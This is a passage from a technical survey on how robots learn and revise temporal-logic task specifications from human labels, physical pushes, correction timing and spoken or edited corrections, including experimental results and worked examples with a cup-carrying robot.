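A person working with a real robot can judge only trajectories the robot can produce. If the learner has a finite model of the environment, it can restrict its search to feasible traces by tracking the environment's state along with the two formulas. Two formulas are then equivalent relative to the environment if no feasible trace satisfies one and violates the other. The theorem still holds under this weaker equivalence, and the bound on the number of questions cannot rise, because formulas that differ only on infeasible traces now count as the same.

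In the Taxi benchmark, for example, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are equivalent, since a taxi cannot deliver a passenger it never picked up. The learner cannot separate these formulas by asking questions in that environment, and does not need to.

This becomes a problem when the environment changes. In another benchmark, DoorKey, a robot has to fetch a key to open a locked door. One target is "keep the door closed until you have the key". Because the door cannot open without the key, this target is equivalent there to "eventually have the key". The learner tries smaller formulas first, so it may well return the shorter one. If someone later moves the robot to a building where the door is unlocked, the shorter formula lets it open the door before fetching the key, a behavior the person who gave the labels never had a chance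 to reject. When Roy and Huang compared every rival, their learner returned the target formula itself in only 30 of 80 environment runs, against 85 of 100 with unrestricted traces. The other formulas it returned were all equivalent to the target on the relevant traces, but someone who wants to reuse a learned specification elsewhere should let the learner ask about a wider range of situations.

### How many labels it took

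Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 targets, with a program as the teacher in every case. Twenty were formulas over three propositions, with no restriction on the traces. The other 16 were tasks in four environments: Taxi, two DoorKey layouts, and a grid called Office world in which a robot fetches coffee and mail and avoids plants. Each configuration ran five times per target.

When the learner compared every competing formula, it identified the target in all 180 runs, regardless of their order. With the smallest formulas first, it needed an average of 16.2 labels for unrestricted traces, including the initial sample of ten. The average rose from 10.6 labels for targets of size 2 to 20.9 for size 7.

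Runs in the environments used 12.5 labels on average, which Roy and Huang describe as 2.5 more than the initial ten. The learner probably asked more than 2.5 later questions on average, because some runs used only five labels in total, so repeated traces in the initial sample seem to count once.

Roy and Huang found that the choice of rival made surprisingly little difference, changing the average number of labels by at most 3%. They tried choosing the smallest rival first, the one that behaves most like the hypothesis, the one that behaves least like it, and the one whose distinguishing trace divides the surviving formulas most evenly. In the driving scenarios of Karagulle and colleagues, by contrast, well-chosen comparisons more than halved the typical number of questions. One likely reason is that the baseline there was a random pair, which may not separate any formulas, whereas every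 distinguishing trace eliminates at least one.

### Stopping early

Comparing every rival means checking many equivalent rewritings of the hypothesis, about 300 per run in the environments. These checks require no work from the teacher. To reduce their number, Roy and Huang tried a learner that checks only the three highest-ranked rivals in each round and stops when none of them leads to a question.

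| Order of rivals | Unrestricted: targets found, top three | Labels, top three / all rivals | Environments: targets found, top three | Labels, top three / all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 of 100 | 15.5 / 16.2 | 40 of 80 | 8.7 / 12.5 |
| Most similar first | 64 of 100 | 13.5 / 15.9 | 40 of 80 | 8.6 / 12.2 |
| Least similar first | 100 of 100 | 16.1 / 16.1 | 41 of 80 | 9.5 / 12.5 |
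| Most even split first | 100 of 100 | 15.7 / 15.7 | 64 of 80 | 10.6 / 12.4 |

Stopping early saves at most about four labels on average and often misses the target. Putting the most similar rivals first works worst on unrestricted traces because the top three are often equivalent to the hypothesis. Many more formulas become equivalent in the environments, where only some traces are feasible. In Office world, for instance, a formula that requires the robot to start in a labelled cell rejects every feasible trace, so all such formulas are equivalent to *false*. With the smallest rivals first, only 5 of 35 Office world runs found the target.

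### Checking the final formula on random traces

A learner that stops early, or that isn't sure the target is within its size limit, can test its final formula on randomly drawn traces. Suppose the formula misjudges more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the traces from some distribution. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with the teacher on $P$ independent traces is at most

$$(1-\epsilon)^P\le e^{-\epsilon P}.$$

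Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives $\epsilon=\ln(1/\delta)/P$. With $\delta=0.05$ and $P=60$, this is $3.00/60\approx0.05$. So if all 60 labels agree with the formula, one can conclude with 95% confidence that it misjudges at most about 5% of traces. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 labels. For the bound to hold, the learner must choose the formula before drawing the traces. Testing only the final formula takes fewer labels than REMAP's tests of every proposal, but 60 is still almost four times as many as the learning took.

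How many failures random tests detect depends on the distribution of traces. On unrestricted traces, the top-three learner failed in 44 runs, and 60 random tests exposed all 44 failures. In the environments, it failed in 135 runs, and 60 tests exposed only 3 of the failures. Using 300 tests exposed 21: all 15 failures in DoorKey, 6 of 105 in Office world and none of 15 in Taxi.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the formulas that escaped detection were wrong on at most 0.2% of random executions by Roy and Huang's estimate, well within the 5% standard. But those rare executions may be the ones that matter. Suppose a robot that moves at random completes a task once in 1,000 attempts. A formula that rejects every execution is then right 99.9% of the time and has about a 94% chance of passing 60 tests, even though a robot given that formula would have no way to succeed.

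In the environments, comparing all the rival formulas corrected all 135 failures with an average of two to four more labels, while 300 random labels left 114 of them undiscovered. These results are the best evidence that distinguishing traces are worth computing.

### What hints save and what wrong hints cost

Roy and Huang also gave the learner correct and incorrect hints. These are the results when it compared every rival within the formulas it was searching:

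| Hint | Unrestricted: targets found | Labels | Environments: targets found | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| Correct type, used to rank | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
| Correct type, used to prune | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| Wrong type, used to rank | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| Wrong type, used to prune | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |
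| Wrong requirement, used to prune | 58 of 100 | 15.1 | not reported | not reported |

Pruning by type saved 10% of the labels on unrestricted traces and 16% in the environments. A correct second-level requirement saved about two labels per run on the targets that had one, and adding the type saved hardly any more. These savings are small, and the counts leave out the effort of answering the hint questions. The simulated teacher also gave the most informative correct requirement that the templates allowed, which a person often would not.

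Ranking is safe because it never removes a formula, but it saves almost no labels when the learner compares every rival. It does help a learner that stops early. With the top-three rule and the smallest rivals first, ranking raised the number of targets found in the environments from 40 to 64 of 80. Pruning saves labels but can permanently lose the target, because the learner leaves the hinted family only when no formula in it fits the labels, and a wrong formula in the family may fit them all. The label counts in the rows for wrong types are low because many of those runs ended early with the wrong formula.

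The 58% figure needs careful interpretation. Roy and Huang chose wrong requirements that were as close to correct as possible. In their example, the target is $\mathbf{GF}a$, the hint is $\mathbf Fa$ and the learner returned $\mathbf{FG}a$. On finite traces, the target and the returned formula differ only when the trace is empty. The experiment counts this as a failure, but no user would notice it. It is unclear how many of the other 41 failures were equally harmless. A learner could also avoid the problem by first using the hint to prune candidates, then comparing the surviving formula with formulas outside the hinted family. That would restore the guarantee but use up some of the labels the hint had saved.

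### Wrong labels and larger formulas

All of these results assume that the teacher never makes a mistake. If a person mislabels one trace in 20, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is about 56%, and a single mistake eliminates the target formula. Once the learner has a hypothesis, its own questions cannot reveal the mistake, because either answer is consistent with one of the two formulas being compared. The learner will therefore return a formula that fits every label, including the incorrect one. The random test would not help much either, because at the same error rate even a correct formula would pass all 60 tests less than 5% of the time.

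In their work on the table-setting robot, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah also assumed perfect labels, but their update rule gives a contradicted formula a small likelihood instead of deleting it, so later answers could in principle make it likely again. A learner that enumerates formulas could assign them such probabilities too, but it would then need more labels and would lose its simple stopping rule. Asking for comparisons as well as labels, as Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues do, might also help where people find labelling difficult.

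People may also struggle with the traces themselves. An unrestricted distinguishing trace can be any sequence of events, including a pickup and a delivery in the same instant. A user may not know whether to call that acceptable or impossible. A model of the environment rules out impossible traces, but someone has to build it. Roy and Huang list a study with human users and noisy labels as future work.

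The other limitation is formula size. In the experiments, the learner searched formulas up to one node larger than the target, a limit that a real user could not supply. If the limit is too low, the target isn't among the candidates and the learner may settle on a wrong formula, as LtlTalk did. If it is too high, time and memory use grow quickly, because each extra node multiplies the number of formulas by roughly seven to ten. With a limit of 8, a run took about 8 seconds. With a limit of 9, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. A version based on a SAT solver needed only about 0.6 GB, but just two of its eight runs finished within ten minutes. It found the right formula in all eight, then spent the remaining time ruling out different encodings of formulas it had already considered.

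Some everyday tasks are far beyond this range. Gavran and colleagues describe one, whose formula has size 15, in which a robot carries red, blue, green and yellow items to four different corners. They have the user teach only "all red from 2,3 to 1,1". LtlTalk generalises the command to other colours and places, and the user can join four such commands with "and". This works because the task consists of separate parts that the user can name. A long rule whose parts depend on one another would still have to be learned as a whole.

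## Updating constraints when a person physically corrects the robot

The learners described so far choose a trajectory and ask someone to judge it. In a physical correction, a person pushes the robot's arm without being asked, because they dislike where it is heading. The robot is still working, so the software must quickly infer what the push implies for the rest of the task.

Keyword searches of preprints, in several wordings, found no method that changes a temporal-logic formula, its thresholds or its weights in response to a push. The methods that learn from pushes adjust the weights of a reward or cost, infer a goal position, or fit a value function. Applying them to formulas, as in the cup-robot calculations below, is an inference that their experiments did not test.

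### The nearest work on formulas and task structure

In the closest STL work, people change the formula themselves. *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) lets a user edit the specification during execution, either to change the robot's behaviour or to respond to a warning that it is about to fail. In the demonstrations, the user gives the robot 15 more seconds to reach an object, adds a clause that keeps it more than 0.3 m from two newly placed cones, and lets it leave the object at either of two depots. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), a user watches a robot imitate a pouring demonstration and then adds the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container" as an LTL formula. Both systems need someone who can state the change as a formula, and a physical push doesn't provide one.

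*Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (Gutierrez, Niekum and colleagues, 2018) uses physical corrections to change the structure of a task model. The model is a finite-state machine in which each node is a skill, such as scooping, together with a classifier for the situations where the skill can start. When the robot fails, a person guides its arm through the rest of the task, and the algorithm splits this demonstration into segments. It compares each segment only with skills that could start in the current situation. If the segment matches one of them, the algorithm retrains that skill, and otherwise it adds a new node. Either way, it adds a transition from the previous skill. For example, a person could teach a pouring robot to remove a lid first.

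The machine determines what the robot does next but doesn't classify trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable, so it is not a specification as an LTLf formula or its automaton is. The paper proposes a user study but reports no results.

### Turning a push into new weights

Many robots treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, assume instead that people push because the robot has the wrong objective. Their robot gives each trajectory $\xi$ a reward $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists features such as the distance to a table and $\theta$ holds their weights. Only the person knows the right weights.

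In principle, the robot should track the probability of every possible $\theta$ and plan for everything the person might do. That is far too slow for a robot arm, so Losey and colleagues keep a single best estimate of $\theta$ and reason about whole trajectories. The robot first converts the push $u$ into the trajectory that the person presumably wanted:

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}u.$$

Here $\xi_r$ is the planned trajectory, $\mu$ sets the size of the change, and the matrix $A$ spreads it smoothly over neighbouring moments, with the start and end of the path fixed. Without that spreading, only the one point where the person pushed would move. The robot then updates its weights and plans again:

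$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big).$$

A feature's weight rises if the corrected trajectory has more of that feature than the planned one, and falls if it has less. The step size $\alpha$ determines how much the weight changes.

The rule comes from a model in which people are exponentially more likely to choose corrections that have a high reward and stay close to the plan. After an approximation around the planned trajectory, only the reward difference $\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r))$ in the log-likelihood depends on $\theta$. Larger weights can always increase this difference, so it has no maximum. Losey and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving far from the initial weights, then set the derivative to zero to get the update.

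Learning a reward also lets one push affect the rest of the task. In one example, a person pushes a robot away from an obstacle, and the new plan also keeps further from a second obstacle. In user studies with a seven-jointed arm, people taught the robot during the task and preferred a robot that learned from their pushes.

Pushes are imprecise, though. Someone who lowers a cup towards a table may accidentally tilt it, and the update would then also change the weight for the cup's angle. Losey and colleagues therefore propose a variant that assumes each push is meant to change one feature. It finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. The person can correct a different feature a moment later.

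As an example of a learner applying this rule to a formula, suppose the cup robot is following trajectory B when someone pushes it away from themselves, towards the shelf. Call the corrected trajectory E.

| Trajectory | Closest to person | Person margin | Closest to shelf | Shelf margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, as planned | 0.8 m | 0.3 | 0.6 m | 0.4 |
| E, after the push | 1.2 m | 0.7 | 0.35 m | 0.15 |

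If the robot scores B and E by a weighted sum of the two margins, with a weight of 1 for the person and 2 for the shelf, B scores $0.3+0.8=1.1$ and E scores $0.7+0.3=1.0$, so B was the better plan under those weights. An update with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 1.4 and 1.75. E now scores about 1.24 and B 1.12, so the robot would choose E. The one-feature variant raises only the person weight, to 1.4, and E again scores higher, at 1.28 to B's 1.22.

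Under the minimum in weighted STL, the same update has the opposite of its intended effect. With the original weights of 1 and 2, B and E tie at 0.3. With the updated weights of 1.4 and 1.75, B scores 0.42 and E scores 0.26, so the robot now prefers B, the trajectory that the person just rejected. This happens because a larger weight on a satisfied clause makes that clause less likely to set the score, the same reversal that came up in fitting weights to comparisons.

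A learner for weighted STL would have to update its weights along the gradient of its own score. With a person weight of 1 and a shelf weight of 2, the person clause sets B's score and the shelf clause sets E's, so E's score minus B's is $0.15\,w_s-0.3\,w_p$. A step of size 1 along the gradient of this difference changes the person weight to 0.7 and the shelf weight to 2.15, and E then scores about 0.32 and B 0.21. A step four times as large would make the person weight negative and break the guarantee that rule-breaking trajectories rank last. Updating the logarithms of the weights would avoid this by keeping the weights positive.

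The update also has to be fast. Bobu and colleagues, who use the same kind of update, would ideally run it 60 times a second, but their planner is too slow, so their robot ignores further pushes until it finishes replanning. These conditions leave time for a small adjustment to a few weights, but not for another four-hour search by the exact solver.

### Several pushes as one correction

Losey and colleagues treat successive pushes as independent evidence, which can mislead a robot when a person cannot fix everything at once. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but squeezes the bag. The second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape.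 If a robot interprets the first push in isolation, it infers that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag.

The cup robot can make the same mistake. Suppose the person's true ratio of shelf weight to person weight is 1.5. They push the robot from B to E, then push it again, away from the shelf, to a trajectory with a person margin of 0.6 and a shelf margin of 0.3. With a person weight of 1, B scores 0.3, E scores 0.225 and the final trajectory scores 0.45, so the first push led to a worse trajectory and the second to one better than B. A learner that treats the first push as a comparison concludes that E beats B, which requires a ratio above 2 and rules out the true ratio. Comparing only the final trajectory with B gives a ratio above 1, which is correct.

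Waiting for the final trajectory has its own cost, because the robot learns nothing until the task is over. The final trajectory can also be a poor guide if the person never managed to fix everything. Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence of $K$ corrections:

$$D(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{K}\alpha^{K-t}R(\xi_h^t,\theta)-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{K}\|u^t\|^2.$$

The first sum adds up the rewards of all the trajectories along the way, with less weight on earlier ones if $\alpha$ is below 1. The second is the person's total effort. The robot then compares $D(\theta)$ with the best value that any sequence of $K$ pushes could have achieved under the same $\theta$. If the person's pushes come close to that best value, $\theta$ explains them well. Finding the best value requires choosing when to push and how hard. This is too slow to do during the task, so the robot computes the value beforehand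 for each candidate $\theta$.

Nine people each corrected the two arms in five episodes, after the researchers had told them which of three possible rewards to convey. The sequence method identified the right reward 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the final-trajectory method and 31% for treating the pushes as independent. The last result is no better than guessing, which would be right about 33% of the time.

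In a simpler simulation with a single robot, the final trajectory worked about as well as the sequence. The sequence helps when fixing one problem creates another. The experiment that showed this advantage used only three candidates and a task designed to have this property, so it probably overstates the gain for ordinary corrections. It is still good evidence that a single push in a longer sequence should not permanently eliminate a candidate.

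### Pushes that no hypothesis explains

A robot whose only features are distances to people and shelves will interpret every push as a correction to those distances, even if the person is worried about noise. To limit this error, Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates how well its features explain each push and learns less from pushes they explain badly.

Calculating the fit for every possible objective would take too long during a task, so the robot uses the directness of the push. It works out the smallest push $u^*$ that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

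$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is a constant. Someone who wants a cup nearer the table will push almost straight down, so they waste little effort and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone trying to turn the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but a much smaller push would have lowered it by that amount, so $\hat\beta$ is low.

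The researchers told 12 people what to correct, so they knew which of the resulting pushes the robot's features covered. They used these pushes to convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the robot's features can explain a push. The robot multiplies the standard update by a factor $p$ between 0 and 1, which depends on that probability and on the size of the feature change. In the weighted-sum example, a push that raised the person weight by 0.4 under the standard rule would raise it by 0.04 if $p$ were 0.1.

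Another 12 people tested the method on a robot that carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model sometimes included the relevant feature and sometimes did not. When the feature was missing, the new method produced trajectories whose features were significantly closer to the right ones than the standard update did, but there was no significant difference when the feature was included. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push does not learn what the person meant by it.

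The check fails when behavior driven by a concern missing from the robot's model also fits a concern the model includes. Bobu and colleagues found this with full demonstrations, in which people guided the arm from start to finish. They asked 12 people to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot's model included only efficiency, the table and a laptop. From one starting position, some of the demonstrations also kept clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people wanted to avoid the laptop. A push could mislead it in the same way. If someone pushes the cup robot away because it blocks their view of a screen, the push also increases its distance from them very directly, so the check will treat the push as well explained by distance even though the person was trying to see the screen.

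A clumsy push can also produce a low score. In weighted STL, the case is clearer when the push reduces every margin at every moment. No weights can fit such a push, so the learner should leave the weights unchanged and ask what is missing.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

The person also chose when to push, and had presumably tolerated the robot's behaviour up to that point. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this choice in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into coloured holes. Each person watched 64 attempts, some aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and could take hold of the gripper at any time. The robot followed fixed plans, although the participants believed it was learning from them, so the data show how people correct a robot that doesn't improve.

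A model that used seven features of the robot's motion predicted whether and when people would step in better than a model that used only how efficiently the robot was moving. The timing of a correction also helped to infer where the person wanted the block to go, but only when the robot had seen just the start of the correction and the correction came in the first 90% of the movement. Once the person had released the gripper, its position showed the goal almost completely, and timing did not improve the inference.

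In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), the same data become pairwise comparisons. Most people had intervened late, and only 876 corrections came early enough to leave a useful stretch of robot motion on both sides of the intervention. Wang and Fitzgerald built comparisons from these in four ways:

- **Whole trajectory:** the corrected motion is better on average than the rest of the robot's plan.
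- **Step by step:** the corrected motion is better at each of 30 matching points along the two paths.
- **Decreasing:** before the intervention, each moment is better than the next.
- **Peak and drop:** the robot's behaviour improves up to some unknown moment and then gets worse until the person steps in. The program estimates the moment and the values in turn until they settle.

They trained a function on each set of comparisons to assign a value to the robot's motion at each moment, relative to a possible goal. They also tested a combined model with one function for "when" (trained on the decreasing comparisons) and another for "how" (trained step by step). The baseline, MILE-2V, adapts an earlier method called MILE. It models people as intervening when the value they want exceeds the value they expect from the robot by more than some threshold, and it also learns, separately, from the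 motions people choose.

In the first test, the models had to infer which position on a grid, with points 1 cm apart, was the intended goal. In the second, they had to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The table gives results from the stage in which the researchers chose their settings. Lower is better in both columns. The goal error is a KL divergence, which measures how far the inferred probabilities are from a distribution centred on the true goal.

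| Comparisons | Goal error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Step by step | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Decreasing | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

So the step-by-step comparisons were best for finding the goal, and the decreasing ones were best for predicting the intervention. In the final comparison, the combined model was best at finding goals, though not significantly better than the step-by-step model, and second to the decreasing model at predicting interventions. It significantly outperformed MILE-2V at both. Results changed little when the models were tested on people whose corrections they had never seen, although MILE-2V became worse at finding goals and the step-by-step model became worse at predicting interventions.

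Comparing each moment before the intervention only with the next worked better than comparing all pairs, which raised the goal error from 0.159 to 0.216 for the decreasing model. An intervention may show that things were getting worse from one moment to the next without implying that the beginning was better than everything after it.

These results are weaker evidence about people's values than the phrase "learned from comparisons" might suggest, because the researchers also gave the models the true goal of each task during training and adjusted the value functions so that the comparisons indicated that goal. The forecasting test also supplied the true goal and used only trajectories that someone eventually corrected. It therefore measures how well a model predicts when a known intervention will happen, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a trajectory that nobody objects to.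 The researchers have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compares two classifiers that decide when a robot should switch on a learned correction. One learned from the robot's own motion just before people intervened, and the other from motion during the corrections. In ten new runs without a person, the first switched on the correction in all ten and the second in none, because a robot working alone rarely reaches the states that people guide it through. But on a marker-insertion task, the better classifier detected only 17 of 36 new interventions. The paper also found that two or three directions of motion accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of people's corrections to a seven-jointed arm. That fits the idea that a push usually has a simple purpose, although motion in one direction can change several clauses of a formula.

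It is unclear how much of this applies to temporal logic. The score of an "always" clause over the motion so far can only fall or stay the same as the robot continues, because it is a minimum over a growing stretch of time. The assumption that the score decreases would therefore fit almost any safety threshold and do little to distinguish between them. For an "eventually" clause, the score so far can only rise or stay the same, which contradicts the assumption.

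The robot's position at the moment of the push also isn't enough to identify the threshold. Someone might push at 1.5 m because they see that the robot will come too close, or at 0.7 m because they were slow to react. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent.

### Three readings of one push

All these methods assume that the learner knows what the push is evidence about. With a formula, a push could be evidence about the weights, the thresholds or the clauses, and the push from B to E is consistent with all three.

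Read as a comparison, the push means that E is better than B. With $w_p=1$, B scores $\min(0.3,\,0.4w_s)$ and E scores $\min(0.7,\,0.15w_s)$, so E scores higher exactly when the ratio $w_s/w_p$ is above 2. Preferring the compromise trajectory D to B requires the same condition, because D has the same shelf margin as E. The push leaves open whether A is better than B, which requires a ratio above 3. This reading forbids nothing, so the robot may still follow B if something blocks every better route.

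As evidence about a threshold, the push says that B was unacceptable and E is acceptable. Parametric STL, as *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, keeps the structure of a formula and replaces its numerical constants and time bounds with unknowns. Writing $\tau$ for the required distance to the person, the new rule is

$$\mathbf G(d_{\text{person}}-\tau\ge 0),\qquad 0.8<\tau\le 1.2,$$

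with distances in metres. Trajectory B is now forbidden and A, which keeps 1.3 m away, is allowed. D comes within 1 m, so its status depends on where in the range $\tau$ lies.

The lower end of this range is more reliable than the upper end. The lower end follows from the assumption that B broke a rule. The upper end also requires that the person would be satisfied with E, but they may only have found it better than B. And if the robot constructed E by deforming its plan, the 1.2 m depends on the designer's choice of $\mu$. Doubling $\mu$ would double the shift in the path from 0.4 m to about 0.8 m and raise the upper limit to about 1.6 m. The upper limit is more reliable if the person guided the arm by hand to where they wanted it.

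The third reading is that the formula lacks a clause. Perhaps the person doesn't mind the robot at 0.8 m but does mind a full cup of coffee at 0.8 m:

$$\mathbf G\big(\textit{carrying}\rightarrow d_{\text{person}}-\tau\ge 0\big).$$

The original 0.5 m rule would still apply at all other times. The push contains no evidence for or against the condition, because the robot was carrying the cup before and after it.

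The readings lead to different behaviour later:

| Later execution | Comparison | Higher threshold | Clause for carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cup, passing at 0.8 m | allowed, but ranks below E | forbidden | forbidden |
| Without the cup, passing at 0.8 m | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| With the cup, passing at 1 m | allowed | depends on $\tau$ | depends on $\tau$ |

Suppose the person later stands in a corridor where the robot can't pass more than 0.7 m away from them. Under the comparison reading, the robot drives past. Under the threshold reading, it waits, even with an empty gripper. Under the third reading, it waits only when it is holding the cup. Any of these behaviors could be annoying or unsafe if the reading is wrong.

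### Choosing the next execution

The robot needs at most two yes-or-no answers to separate the three readings. On its way back from delivering the cup, it can pass the person at 0.8 m with an empty gripper and ask whether that was acceptable. A "no" supports the higher threshold, since the other two readings both allow this pass. After a "yes", the robot can ask about passing at 0.8 m with the cup, by performing B again or by showing a recording. If the person accepts that too, the push was only a comparison, and if they reject it, the clause for carrying remains. These executions work like distinguishing traces, except that the candidates now include different interpretations of what the person did.

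A test at 1 m would be less useful at first, because a robot with a threshold of 0.9 m and one with no new threshold would both allow it. Once the person has rejected 0.8 m, a test at 1 m is the best choice because it halves the range for $\tau$. One more label after that narrows the range to 10 cm.

It would be risky to rely on whether the person pushes again instead of asking, because they may be busy or may have given up on correcting the robot. Overcautious mistakes are also harder to discover. If the robot wrongly treats the push as only a comparison, it may come too close again, and the person can push it again. But if it wrongly raises the threshold for all situations, it will always keep its distance, and the person will never see the behaviour they would have accepted. An overcautious rule can therefore remain in place indefinitely unless the robot sometimes asks about behaviour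 the rule forbids, using a recording if performing it might be dangerous.

Even two clear answers leave the third reading somewhat ambiguous. The person may care whether the robot is carrying anything, or only whether it is carrying a hot drink. If they were sitting when the robot had the cup and standing when it came back, they may instead care about being approached while seated. To tell these apart, the robot has to change one condition at a time, such as by passing the same seated person at 0.8 m with an empty cup.

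## Updating specifications from spoken corrections during a task

A push alone doesn't show why a person corrected the robot, but a sentence can. For example, "Keep a metre away from me when you're carrying something hot" specifies the threshold, the person and the condition. However, the robot may mistranslate the sentence, the speaker may leave out a number or be wrong about the facts, and the correction may come too late for the robot to follow.

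### From a sentence to a changed formula

Suppose the cup robot passes someone at 0.8 m, and the person says, "Not so close with that." The software then has to:

1. Decide what the words refer to. "That" is probably the cup, and "close" probably means close to the speaker.
2. Translate the sentence, for example as $\mathbf G(\textit{carrying}\rightarrow d_{\text{person}}-\tau\ge 0)$. The speaker gave no value for $\tau$, so the robot must ask for one or assume one.
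3. Choose the kind of change. The new clause could sit alongside the old 0.5 m rule or replace it. If the person had said "you can come closer", the robot would have to relax a rule instead.
4. Check the result. "Stay a metre away" contradicts "put the cup in my hand" everywhere, while "stay a metre away" and "reach the desk" conflict only if the corridor is too narrow.
5. Continue from the current state, keeping track of what the robot has already done.

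Software can misapply a spoken correction by evaluating it from the start of the task. Suppose the robot has come within 0.8 m of the person and is now further away, and the person says, "Always stay at least a metre from me." If the software adds $\mathbf G(d_{\text{person}}-1\ge 0)$ and counts the earlier motion, the clause is already false, so a planner that must satisfy the formula will find no plan. Maximising robustness doesn't solve the problem, because the clause's robustness is its minimum over time, which can no longer rise above −0.2. Passing the person again at 0.85 m would not lower this minimum, even though the person asked the robot to stay at least a metre away.

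The new clause should therefore apply from the moment the person speaks. But if the robot is still 0.8 m away then, it violates the clause immediately. The formula $\mathbf F_{[0,3]}\mathbf G(d_{\text{person}}-1\ge 0)$ gives the robot three seconds to back off and requires it to stay at least 1 m away from then on.

"Eventually" clauses have the reverse problem. If the robot has already been through the kitchen when someone says "go to the kitchen", a clause evaluated from the start of the task is already true, so the robot does nothing.

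The old clauses, however, must keep their history. A robot that has picked up a parcel and not yet delivered it would forget the delivery if the software restarted the whole formula. Formula progression, the rewriting step in Roy and Huang's search for distinguishing traces, gives the right combination. If $h$ is the trace so far, $\varphi$ the old formula and $\psi$ the new clause, the specification for the remaining steps is

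$$\text{prog}(\varphi,h)\wedge\psi.$$

Deadlines work the same way. If the robot has used 20 seconds of a 30-second limit and the person extends the limit to 45 seconds, 25 seconds remain.

### Editing a formula while the robot runs

In *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, the user writes each change as a formula, so the system does not infer changes from speech or behaviour. Event-based STL adds outside events to STL, as in "whenever the *pick* signal arrives, get within 1 unit of the object within 30 seconds". The user can join a new formula to the old one with "and" or "or", replace a predicate, or change a time interval.

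The system turns the specification into an automaton and tracks the robot's current state in it. When a correction adds a formula with "and", the system builds an automaton for the new formula and pairs its initial state with the current state of the old one, so the robot keeps its progress on the old task and starts the new one from the beginning. When a correction uses "or", the system keeps both automata and, at each step, follows the one it can currently satisfy by the larger margin. Choosing at each step lets the robot react to changes, but the robot may also switch back and forth between the two alternatives.

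An edit to an existing clause can come too late. For example, if the robot had to visit a room and has already done so, changing the room's location has no effect. The system detects this by checking whether the automaton can still reach a transition that uses the edited predicate. If it can't, the system notifies the user and suggests adding the visit as a new task.

The researchers demonstrated each kind of edit on a mobile robot that carries objects to a depot:

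| Edit during the task | Time to apply it |
|---|---|
| Extend a deadline from 30 to 45 seconds | 0.005 s |
| Fetch a different object and keep the arm closer to the body | 0.009 s |
| Avoid two newly placed cones | 0.23 s |
| Allow a second depot | about 3.75 s |

The robot normally computed a new command every 0.14 seconds, so the last edit took as long as about 27 commands. The robot may have to pause for an edit like this. Building the automaton takes most of the edit time. The demonstrations show that the edits work on a real robot, but a motion-capture system supplied the positions of all objects, and the paper reports no success rates.

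The word "or" needs particular care. In another example from the paper, a robot must respond to an alarm by going to one place while avoiding a certain spot, or by going to a second place. The avoidance rule belongs only to the first alternative, so a robot heading for the second place is allowed to drive over the spot. Someone who says "or go to the other corner" almost certainly wants the rule to apply either way. In the depot demonstration, the researchers repeated the entire task in the second alternative, changing only the depot. Software that translates speech would have to repeat the shared requirements in this way without being told.

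### The smallest change that makes a task possible

*On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) studies how to find the closest specification that a robot can satisfy when it cannot satisfy the original one.

Each transition of a specification automaton has a condition, such as "not in zone 0, in zone 1 and in zone 2". A revision can delete parts of these conditions but cannot add requirements, states or transitions. The revised automaton therefore accepts everything the original accepted, and usually more. The size of a revision is the number of parts it deletes, so reducing the example to "in zone 2" has size 2.

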